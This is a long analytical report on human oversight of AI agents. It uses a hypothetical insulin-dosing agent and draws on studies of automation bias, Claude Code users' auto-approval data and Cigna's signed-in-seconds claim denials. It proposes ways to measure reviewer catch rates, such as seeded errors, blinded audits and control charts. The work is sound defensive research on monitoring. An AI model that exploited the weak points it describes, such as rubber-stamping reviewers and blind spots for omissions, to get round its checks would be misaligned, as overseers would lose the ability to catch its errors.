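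Severity is harder to judge outside medicine because other fields have no agreed list of serious conditions. A change to a company's lunch menu page and a change to its payment system may look equally small in the code, so the system's owner has to rank the possible damage beforehand.

Reversibility probably deserves more weight for general agents than it has in medical law. Rule 11 covers irreversible harm to the patient, but neither it nor the US test covers whether someone can undo the software's action, which may be the most useful criterion for a software agent. Engineers can restore an earlier version of a program within minutes, so they can reasonably review some changes afterwards, but they cannot recall customer data that the agent has sent to the wrong address.

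The recipient matters because not everyone can judge an output. An engineer can check a proposed change, but a customer who receives the wrong refund notice will probably believe it.

Two of the criteria do not apply directly to an AI agent, but their purposes still do. The US rule on inputs excludes raw signals from the exemption because a doctor may be unable to interpret them. The equivalent test for an agent is whether reviewers can see and understand the inputs it used. A professional licence shows that the reviewer is competent and accountable. A company can instead name someone with the skill to judge the action and the authority to refuse it, such as the budget holder or the engineer responsible for the program.

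### Official frameworks for agents

Singapore's framework for agents relies on much the same criteria. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its voluntary, cross-industry *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they use it, and set checkpoints that require a person's approval. They should also apply technical controls, including testing, and inform and train the agent's users.

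Under this framework, a company would choose checkpoints for its purchasing agent based on what the agent can access, how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone could reverse it, rather than assign the agent to a class. This suits an agent whose permissions change, because the company can repeat the assessment whenever it adds a tool. The weakness is that the company makes all these judgements about itself, whereas a maker of class IIa software in Europe has to convince a notified body.

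The EU's AI Act has no separate class for agents. A system's use determines whether it is high-risk. An agent that orders office supplies on its own would normally not be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be, even if a manager approved every decision. A software agent could also be high-risk if it served as a safety component in the electricity or water supply.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight, and the Act's criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But those criteria apply to the model, and the same model could run the diabetes agent in setting 1 or setting 5.

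### Limits on each action instead of a product class

The differences between the five settings support the view that agents need limits on each action rather than a product class. The same product and model get five different results in the table, and an administrator can switch settings in seconds, so a class that a regulator assigns before sale may soon be out of date. A limit on the agent's account applies every time the agent acts.

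Safin and Balta offer practical ways to set such limits, though they do not argue against product classes. A designer can withhold tools from the agent, restrict what it may do with the tools it has, or hold its changes as drafts before they become final. They describe an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page. It can run almost unsupervised because it cannot change any official record. They regard an agent that carries out every step of a procurement by itself as the hardest kind to deploy.

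Limits on single actions also have a weakness, because individually harmless actions can add up. In setting 5, the agent may raise the dose by only 2 units a week, but after ten weeks a patient who started on 20 units could be taking 40. A purchasing agent with a limit of €500 per order could spend €5,400 in a day through twelve orders of €450. Totals therefore need limits too, such as the maximum dose that UpDoc's clinicians set.

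Limits also provide no evidence that the agent is good at its task. An insulin agent that stayed within its limits could still adjust the dose in the wrong direction every week, and a clinic lacks both the patients and the expertise to check for this before it starts using the agent. Under a product class, the maker must produce that evidence, and an outside body can reject it.

For medicine, it is better to keep the class and write the limits into the intended use. The maker of the diabetes agent would seek authorisation for changes of up to 2 units a week, below a ceiling the doctor sets, for adults with type 2 diabetes. Raising the limit would then be a product change that the maker would have to justify. For an agent that buys printer paper, a spending limit and a named manager are probably enough.

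## How human review weakens in practice: the evidence

In setting 3, the diabetes agent's orders take effect only after a doctor approves them, so the patient's safety depends on how well the doctor checks them first. Even a careful doctor can start approving orders without independently judging whether they are right.

Human review probably weakens most often because reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right. If 98 of every 100 orders are right, a doctor who checks them all learns that checking rarely finds an error. Workload also weakens review, since a doctor with forty orders at the end of a shift has little time for each. Managers can add to the time pressure by setting targets. Defaults can favour acceptance, for example if approving takes one click but rejecting means filling in a form. A doctor who has not worked out a dose for two years may also lose the skill to notice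 a wrong one.

Reviewers can also face consequences for disagreeing with the system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that experts who wrongly overrule an AI have to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer. This is plausible, but Tucker's comment does not measure the effect.

Researchers studying the other routes have often tested what people do when advice is wrong, but they have seldom followed the same reviewers long enough to see their checking decline.

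### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six written cases and asked them to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs. The advice came from software that estimates the risk of death, not from a language model, and it was often poor because the cases were unusually complex. Each doctor received one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random, on all but one case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

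| What the doctor saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no group differed significantly from doctors without advice. Those shown one recommendation chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this effect was not significantly weaker when the advice was poor. They still did well overall because they often adjusted a poor recommendation by one step, such as giving a little less fluid.

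This result does not support the FDA's preference for a list over a single output, although the difference between one recommendation and several options could be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about drift, because each doctor saw advice on at most five cases and the median session lasted 18 minutes.

A convincing source can make wrong advice much harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

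In 48 decisions, however, the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the model kept it in only 8 of 23. Each doctor answered twice, so the study shows who changed their mind, but it does not prove that the citations were the cause. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and doctors whom the model had already persuaded may have judged its citations more generously.

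*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

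Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. Because the trial was randomised, it is fairly certain that the errors caused the lower scores. But the comparison group received good advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

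Doctors may trust an agent more because they can watch it work. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares a language model that used tools with the same model without them. Doctors made fewer errors in total about whether to trust the model when it used tools, but they still trusted it in 49 cases when it was wrong, compared with five cases in which they distrusted it when it was right.

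### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who has lost the skill to do a task cannot notice what the software misses. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

The larger and more recent study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

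Each doctor served as their own comparison, which is a strength, but only 13 took part, and several inexperienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. The margin of error for experienced doctors is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%.

An earlier study in Poland did find a decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises these results.

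The Polish study used real patients and very experienced doctors, but it could not isolate the effect of AI. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits changed instead.

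That distinction affects the remedy, because a doctor can correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but do not establish that it occurs.

### The mammogram experiment of 2023

The best-known earlier experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

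| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The design shows the immediate effect of a wrong suggestion well, but it cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them. The percentages also do not indicate how often radiologists miss errors in practice, where software is wrong at a different rate and the decisions affect real patients.

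Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as AI advice. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. Replacing the software with a human adviser would not necessarily make a reviewer more independent.

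### Advice in working clinics

Clinicians can ignore most of a system's advice and still accept much of what is harmful. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where staff could ask a language model to comment on their notes. In 62% of the 1,469 consultations that physicians reviewed, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. But the model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42.

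The reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result. They had to infer from the records whether a clinician had followed the advice, so some of the 67 clinicians may have reached the same decision without it. Still, the study is a reason not to treat frequent disagreement as proof of careful review.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of another chatbot. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against doctors copying it wholesale in ordinary care, but the comparison covered all consultations, so it does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

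### Developers who stop approving each action

Software developers provide better evidence of drift because many use the same agent hundreds of times. The AI company Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a request and the agent's next stop.

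Anthropic believes users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the company's view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

The other reading is that users stopped reviewing each action and did not replace that review with interruptions. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, and the news site The Decoder concluded that they "don't intervene much more often" than new ones. Many interruptions also had purposes other than checking safety. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

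The data cannot fully distinguish between the two interpretations. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and nobody counted how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

Later figures from the company support the second reading, at least for single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone proves little, since most requests were probably harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

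The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also used the result to support replacing individual approvals with an automated check, which has been the default for many users since August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Even so, the testers' refusal rate was so low that it is hard to believe they were reading each request.

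Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent showed them, but only 3% of its single requests. Some of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than errors. Still, people seem to consider a question when it is worth their attention, and to stop doing so after many similar ones.

### Cigna's signed denials

Formal sign-off can also involve almost no review from the start. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A program called PxDx compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Claims that did not match went to a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denial.

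Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took ten seconds.

The system was apparently meant to work like this, so it was not a case of autonomy drift. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built it, told ProPublica that manual review of every denial would be an "administrative hassle". Reviewers were under pressure from a heavy workload, approval in batches, and monthly scorecards of how many cases each doctor had cleared. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes similar pressure in other work at Cigna, where dashboards allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive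 treatment in advance.

Cigna called the 2023 report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

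A missing diagnosis code takes little time to confirm, as Cigna says, but some denials required medical judgement. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had found a deficiency, and paid only after an outside doctor overruled the denial.

Members sued Cigna in California in 2023, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. In March 2025 the California judge dismissed the main claim, for unpaid benefits, but allowed two others to continue. One alleges that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests, and the other that it broke state law, which the plaintiffs say requires doctors, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. In August, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) left two named plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes March 2027 as the end of arguments over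 whether the case can be a class action. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Cigna's doctors could have opened the files. But Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot perform the oversight policies assign to them, even if they try.

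Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a computer, some require that an official can override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues from experiments and field studies that people do this badly, because they defer to wrong outputs and override correct ones.

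Green then argues that such a policy can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the official who signed off. Green would therefore require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

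The medical experiments suggest that human review is unreliable rather than impossible. Doctors in the sepsis study made far better choices than the system advised, and those in the dermatology study corrected 110 of their own mistakes with the model's help while changing only 23 right answers to wrong ones. But these overall results don't show how well people resist the system when it is wrong, and those are the cases oversight is meant for. In such cases, results within a single study ranged from 23 of 25 to 8 of 23.

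Green's demand for evidence that human oversight works is therefore more convincing than general pessimism about it. People's ability to oversee a system depends on the task, the interface and the conditions of work, so someone has to test it. The FDA's expectation that a professional will have "sufficient time and training" is an assumption of the kind Green criticises.

### Training, design and independent judgement

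Training in AI does not reliably protect reviewers. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the damage, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. Skill in the task itself seems more useful. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found that more advanced radiology training had a strong protective effect, but it involved only about 20 residents and used written cases instead of images.

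*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a diabetes agent shows the latest kidney result beside the proposed dose, the doctor can check the dose against it in seconds. A paragraph of fluent reasoning may only make the dose more persuasive, as the citations seem to have done in dermatology.

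Designers can also ask reviewers to make fewer decisions. Developers treated plans differently from single requests, which suggests that a clinic might get better review from one weekly decision about a patient's treatment plan than from a dozen separate approvals, as long as the plan sets the doses or their limits.

Forcing people to decide before they see the system's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not fully solve the problem, because the dermatology doctors also committed to an answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one when a citation seemed to support the model. It does leave a record of the doctor's first answer, which makes such changes visible. However, a doctor who has to choose an insulin dose before seeing the agent's has already done much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

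## Measuring whether people still make the decision

If a diabetes clinic runs its agent in setting 3, where orders wait for a doctor's approval, it cannot learn from published experiments whether its doctors still check those orders, because results differ too much between tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

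The clinic could instead fill in a checklist confirming that it has trained its doctors and that the agent has a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of whether overseers notice wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every item while its reviewers miss most errors. Tests give direct evidence, but they take money and expertise, and their results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist leaves doubt.

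### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, because software can count it automatically. But it mixes two quantities. If reviewers never reject a correct output, then:

override rate = error rate × catch rate

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 orders, 5% of them are wrong, and doctors catch 80% of those. That makes 50 wrong orders and 40 overrides. A year later, the clinic counts only 10 overrides per 1,000 orders. The table gives two possible explanations.

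| Per 1,000 orders | At launch | Later, if doctors check less | Later, if the software has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 12.5 (1.25%) |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Overrides | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong orders that doctors approve | 10 | 40 | 2.5 |

The last two columns have the same override rate, but doctors approve 16 times as many wrong orders in one as in the other.

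A steady override rate is no more reassuring, because doctors also make needless overrides, such as changing 22 units to 24 out of personal preference. If they caught only 10 of the 50 errors but changed 30 correct orders, there would again be 40 overrides.

Research on alerts that warn doctors about a drug order has the same problem. A doctor overrides an alert by keeping the order despite the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and a high override rate did not mean poor judgement. In one study, doctors overrode 93.0% of dose alerts, and experts agreed with 88.8% of those overrides. In another, doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts about kidney function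 (78.2%), but experts agreed with only 29.4% of those overrides.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Doctors overrode 92.9% of them. Most of these overrides were justified, because only 28 of the alerts suited the patient's condition, and the researchers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate overall. But the doctors did poorly on the 28 suitable alerts, overriding 15 of them. The researchers had picked types of alert that doctors often override, so the system as a whole probably produced a smaller share of unsuitable alerts.

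Automatic logs can also undercount overrides. An earlier study by the same group, based only on logs, put the override rate at 61.9%. When Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had withdrawn an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed were overridden.

### A monitoring procedure

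The clinic can monitor its doctors' review in five steps:

1. Record a baseline at launch.
2. Log each output and the final decision.
3. Choose the measures, including at least one that estimates the catch rate directly.
4. Set thresholds in advance.
5. Investigate when a measure crosses its threshold.

The baseline should cover several months, because doctors are likely to take unusual care with a new tool in the first weeks. It should also record how each doctor works, because doctors differ widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that a physician changed in AI-written visit notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor who changes 5% of the words may have stopped reading the notes, or may always have edited lightly. The vendor supplied this measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so a clinic should check that its logging works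 before relying on it.

The log should include the agent's proposal, the software version, what the doctor opened, the time taken, the final order and any change to it in the following days. Record systems can already supply much of this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow how 75 professionals handled AI drafts of messages to patients. The software wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of messages received no reply. Counting drafts for unanswered messages as rejections would make the staff seem far more critical than they were. The clinic should also record which orders reach a doctor at all. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

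Managers need to set thresholds before they see the results because they can explain away almost any decline afterwards. The clinic might decide, for example, to investigate if the catch rate falls below a set level in two months out of three. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), similarly recommends manual review when automated processing falls outside set tolerances.

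*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives three conditions for effective oversight that can also guide an investigation: errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work. An overdose may have got past a doctor because the screen left out the latest kidney result, because there were 60 orders to approve before lunch, or because the "reject" button did not cancel the order. Retraining the doctor would fix none of these problems. While the clinic looks for the cause, it can reduce the number of orders per doctor or return the agent to setting 2, where it only recommends a dose. The clinic needs a new baseline after a major software update.

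### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly, because the clinic plants the errors and knows how many there are. Airports have used such tests for years. Security screeners almost never see a real bomb, so a system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener notices and gives feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

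These scores may overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% of images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of images of closed bags. Fake-looking threats are generally easier to spot, so the true detection rate is probably lower than 88%. The scores are still useful for comparisons, since screeners who do better on them also do better on a separate certification test.

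Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a test session, they missed 12%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to cancer being rarer in routine work, where about 1% of images showed it, compared with half in the test session. The two settings also differed in other ways, but whatever the cause, a test session alone would have overstated how well the radiologists detected cancer in routine work.

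To copy this method, the diabetes clinic would create fictitious patients and place wrong orders for them in the doctors' normal queue. One order might raise the insulin dose of a patient whose blood sugar has been low all week. If a doctor approved it, the system would block it before it reached a pharmacy and notify the doctor that it was a test.

The result depends on which kinds of errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that people also find omissions hard to spot because they have to recognise what is absent. The clinic should therefore plant some orders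 in which the agent's summary leaves out something important, such as a recent hospital admission.

The test should include correct orders as well as wrong ones, just as Evans and colleagues included 50 normal mammograms. Otherwise, a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so those results cannot show which AI reviewer is most useful.

Reports should give the share of errors caught, not the share of doctors who ever missed one. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reports. That sounds like near-total failure, but it is roughly what would happen if doctors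 caught half of the errors. Even a doctor with an 80% catch rate would miss at least one error in four about 59% of the time. (Both calculations assume that errors are equally hard and that doctors catch each one independently.)

Seeding, or planting cases for reviewers to find, can measure review but may not improve it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether planted cases helped people detect tumours in laboratory tasks. They found no convincing gain in sensitivity over having two people read each image.

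### Audits, first judgements and withheld outputs

Seeded tests cover only errors that someone thought to plant. In a *blinded audit*, reviewers look for real errors among the orders that doctors approved. An independent specialist sees the patient's record but not the agent's dose or the doctor's decision, and writes down the range of acceptable doses. Someone else then compares the approved order with that range.

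An audit can distinguish between the two explanations for the fall to 10 overrides. Suppose the specialist examines 200 of the 990 orders that doctors approved unchanged. If doctors now catch only 20% of errors, 40 of those 990 orders are wrong, and the specialist should find about eight. If the software has improved, only two or three are wrong, and the specialist will probably find one or none.

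*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a small audit that recorded the software's errors separately from the doctors' corrections. In 50 AI drafts, the researchers found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of treatment that nobody had given. Six doctors worked from the draft containing the fabrication, and all but the least experienced removed it. One fabrication is far too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors, but a count of edits alone would not have shown whether they caught this one.

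The auditors need written criteria, because an insulin dose often has no single right answer. In Park and colleagues' study, agreement on whether a doctor had responded appropriately was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported a kappa of 0.93 for 300 overrides judged against set criteria. Its reviewers did not know how often each doctor overrode alerts, so a doctor's reputation could not influence them.

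The sample of decisions audited should include every kind of outcome. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who properly considers a successful candidate's application but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. An audit of only the people hired would miss that rejection.

Another method is to ask doctors to choose a dose before they see the agent's, perhaps in a random tenth of cases. The clinic can then count how often doctors abandon a right answer for a wrong one, as in the dermatology experiment, and how often the agent corrects them. However, committing to an answer first makes people think, so doctors may be more careful in these cases than in the rest.

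The clinic can also withhold the agent's output entirely in a random share of suitable cases. Suppose doctors who see the agent's dose approve it unchanged 98% of the time, while doctors who do not see it choose the same dose 70% of the time. The gap of 28 percentage points is an estimate of how much the output changes decisions, so it is the closest of these measures to de facto autonomy. The approval rate alone is not enough, because if doctors working alone chose the agent's dose 97% of the time, a 98% approval rate would mostly reflect real agreement.

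Random selection is essential because doctors who could choose when to work alone would probably pick the easy cases. The result does not show whether the agent's influence is good, so an auditor still has to judge which doses were better. The cases doctors handle alone can also be used to check whether they can still do the task. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests periodically testing operators' decisions without the system's support.

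### Supporting signs in the log

Four other measures are cheap to collect. None of them proves that review has failed, but they can show where to look.

**Review time.** The clinic can ask a few careful doctors to review some simple orders and treat their fastest time as the shortest plausible one. If that is 15 seconds, it can track the share of approvals that took less. Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per denial would fall below any plausible minimum. Drug and safety alerts also often get only a few seconds. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-up alerts, or roughly 5 seconds each. A short review can still be legitimate if the doctor has just seen the patient, and a long one may only mean that someone left the screen open.

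A rise in cases per reviewer, such as from 20 orders a shift to 60, is a warning even if nothing else has changed yet. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

One measure is whether the person opened the source data before deciding. A doctor who never opens the laboratory results can catch only errors that are visible in the order itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that checked financial briefs with wrong figures planted in them. The model caught a third of the errors with one look at the source data and all of them with nine. The experiment involved no people, but the same limit applies to anyone who has to compare a number with its source.

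The clinic should log every change to default permissions that lets the agent do more without asking, such as a switch from setting 3 to setting 4. Users of coding agents made many such changes as they gained experience.

### Sample size and a control chart

A clinic needs quite a lot of seeded errors to detect even a large decline. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of seeded errors it needs in each period is:

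n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.7 is the average of the two catch rates. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 293 per period.

Seeding is especially useful when real errors are rare. To find 81 real errors without it, auditors would have to examine about 1,620 orders at an error rate of 5% and 16,200 at 0.5%.

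A *control chart* lets the clinic watch for a decline without waiting until the end of a long period. Suppose the clinic plants 20 errors a month and doctors catch 80% of them at baseline, or about 16. If that rate holds, they will by chance catch 12 or fewer in about 3% of months, and 10 or fewer in about 0.3%. The clinic draws a warning line at 12 and an action line at 10. It investigates after one month at or below the action line, or two months out of three at or below the warning line. The chart shows eight months of invented data.

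```
Seeded errors caught, out of 20

17 |  x           x
16 |----------x---------------------  baseline
15 |      x
14 |                  x
13 |                      x
12 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - x - -   warning line
11 |                              x
10 |================================  action line
   +--------------------------------
      1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   month
```

No month reaches the action line, but months 7 and 8 are both at or below the warning line, so the clinic investigates. Doctors caught 65 of 80 errors (81%) in the first four months and 50 of 80 (62.5%) in the last four. The warning rule is useful because if the true catch rate were 60%, only about one month in four would reach the action line.

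The chart should combine results for the whole clinic. In the mammogram study, each radiologist saw about eight planted cases on average. A doctor who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a one-in-five chance of missing three or more out of eight, so ranking doctors on such numbers would mostly reflect luck. A practice with only two or three doctors may have to pool its results with other clinics that use the same agent.

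### Plans, single actions and irreversible steps

People may be good at catching errors in one kind of item an agent gives them to review and poor at catching them in another, so the clinic needs to test each kind separately. The roles that Feng and colleagues describe help in designing these tests, because an approver can be tested on requests, while an observer has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

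| What people oversee | Seeded test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | A month's treatment plan that ignores failing kidneys | Share of flawed plans that doctors correct |
| Single actions | An order for the wrong dose | Catch rate, and the share of actions that nobody reviews |
| Irreversible steps | A request to send a dose based on another patient's results | Catch rate, and any step taken without approval |
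| A running agent | A fault in a test copy of the agent | Time until someone stops it |

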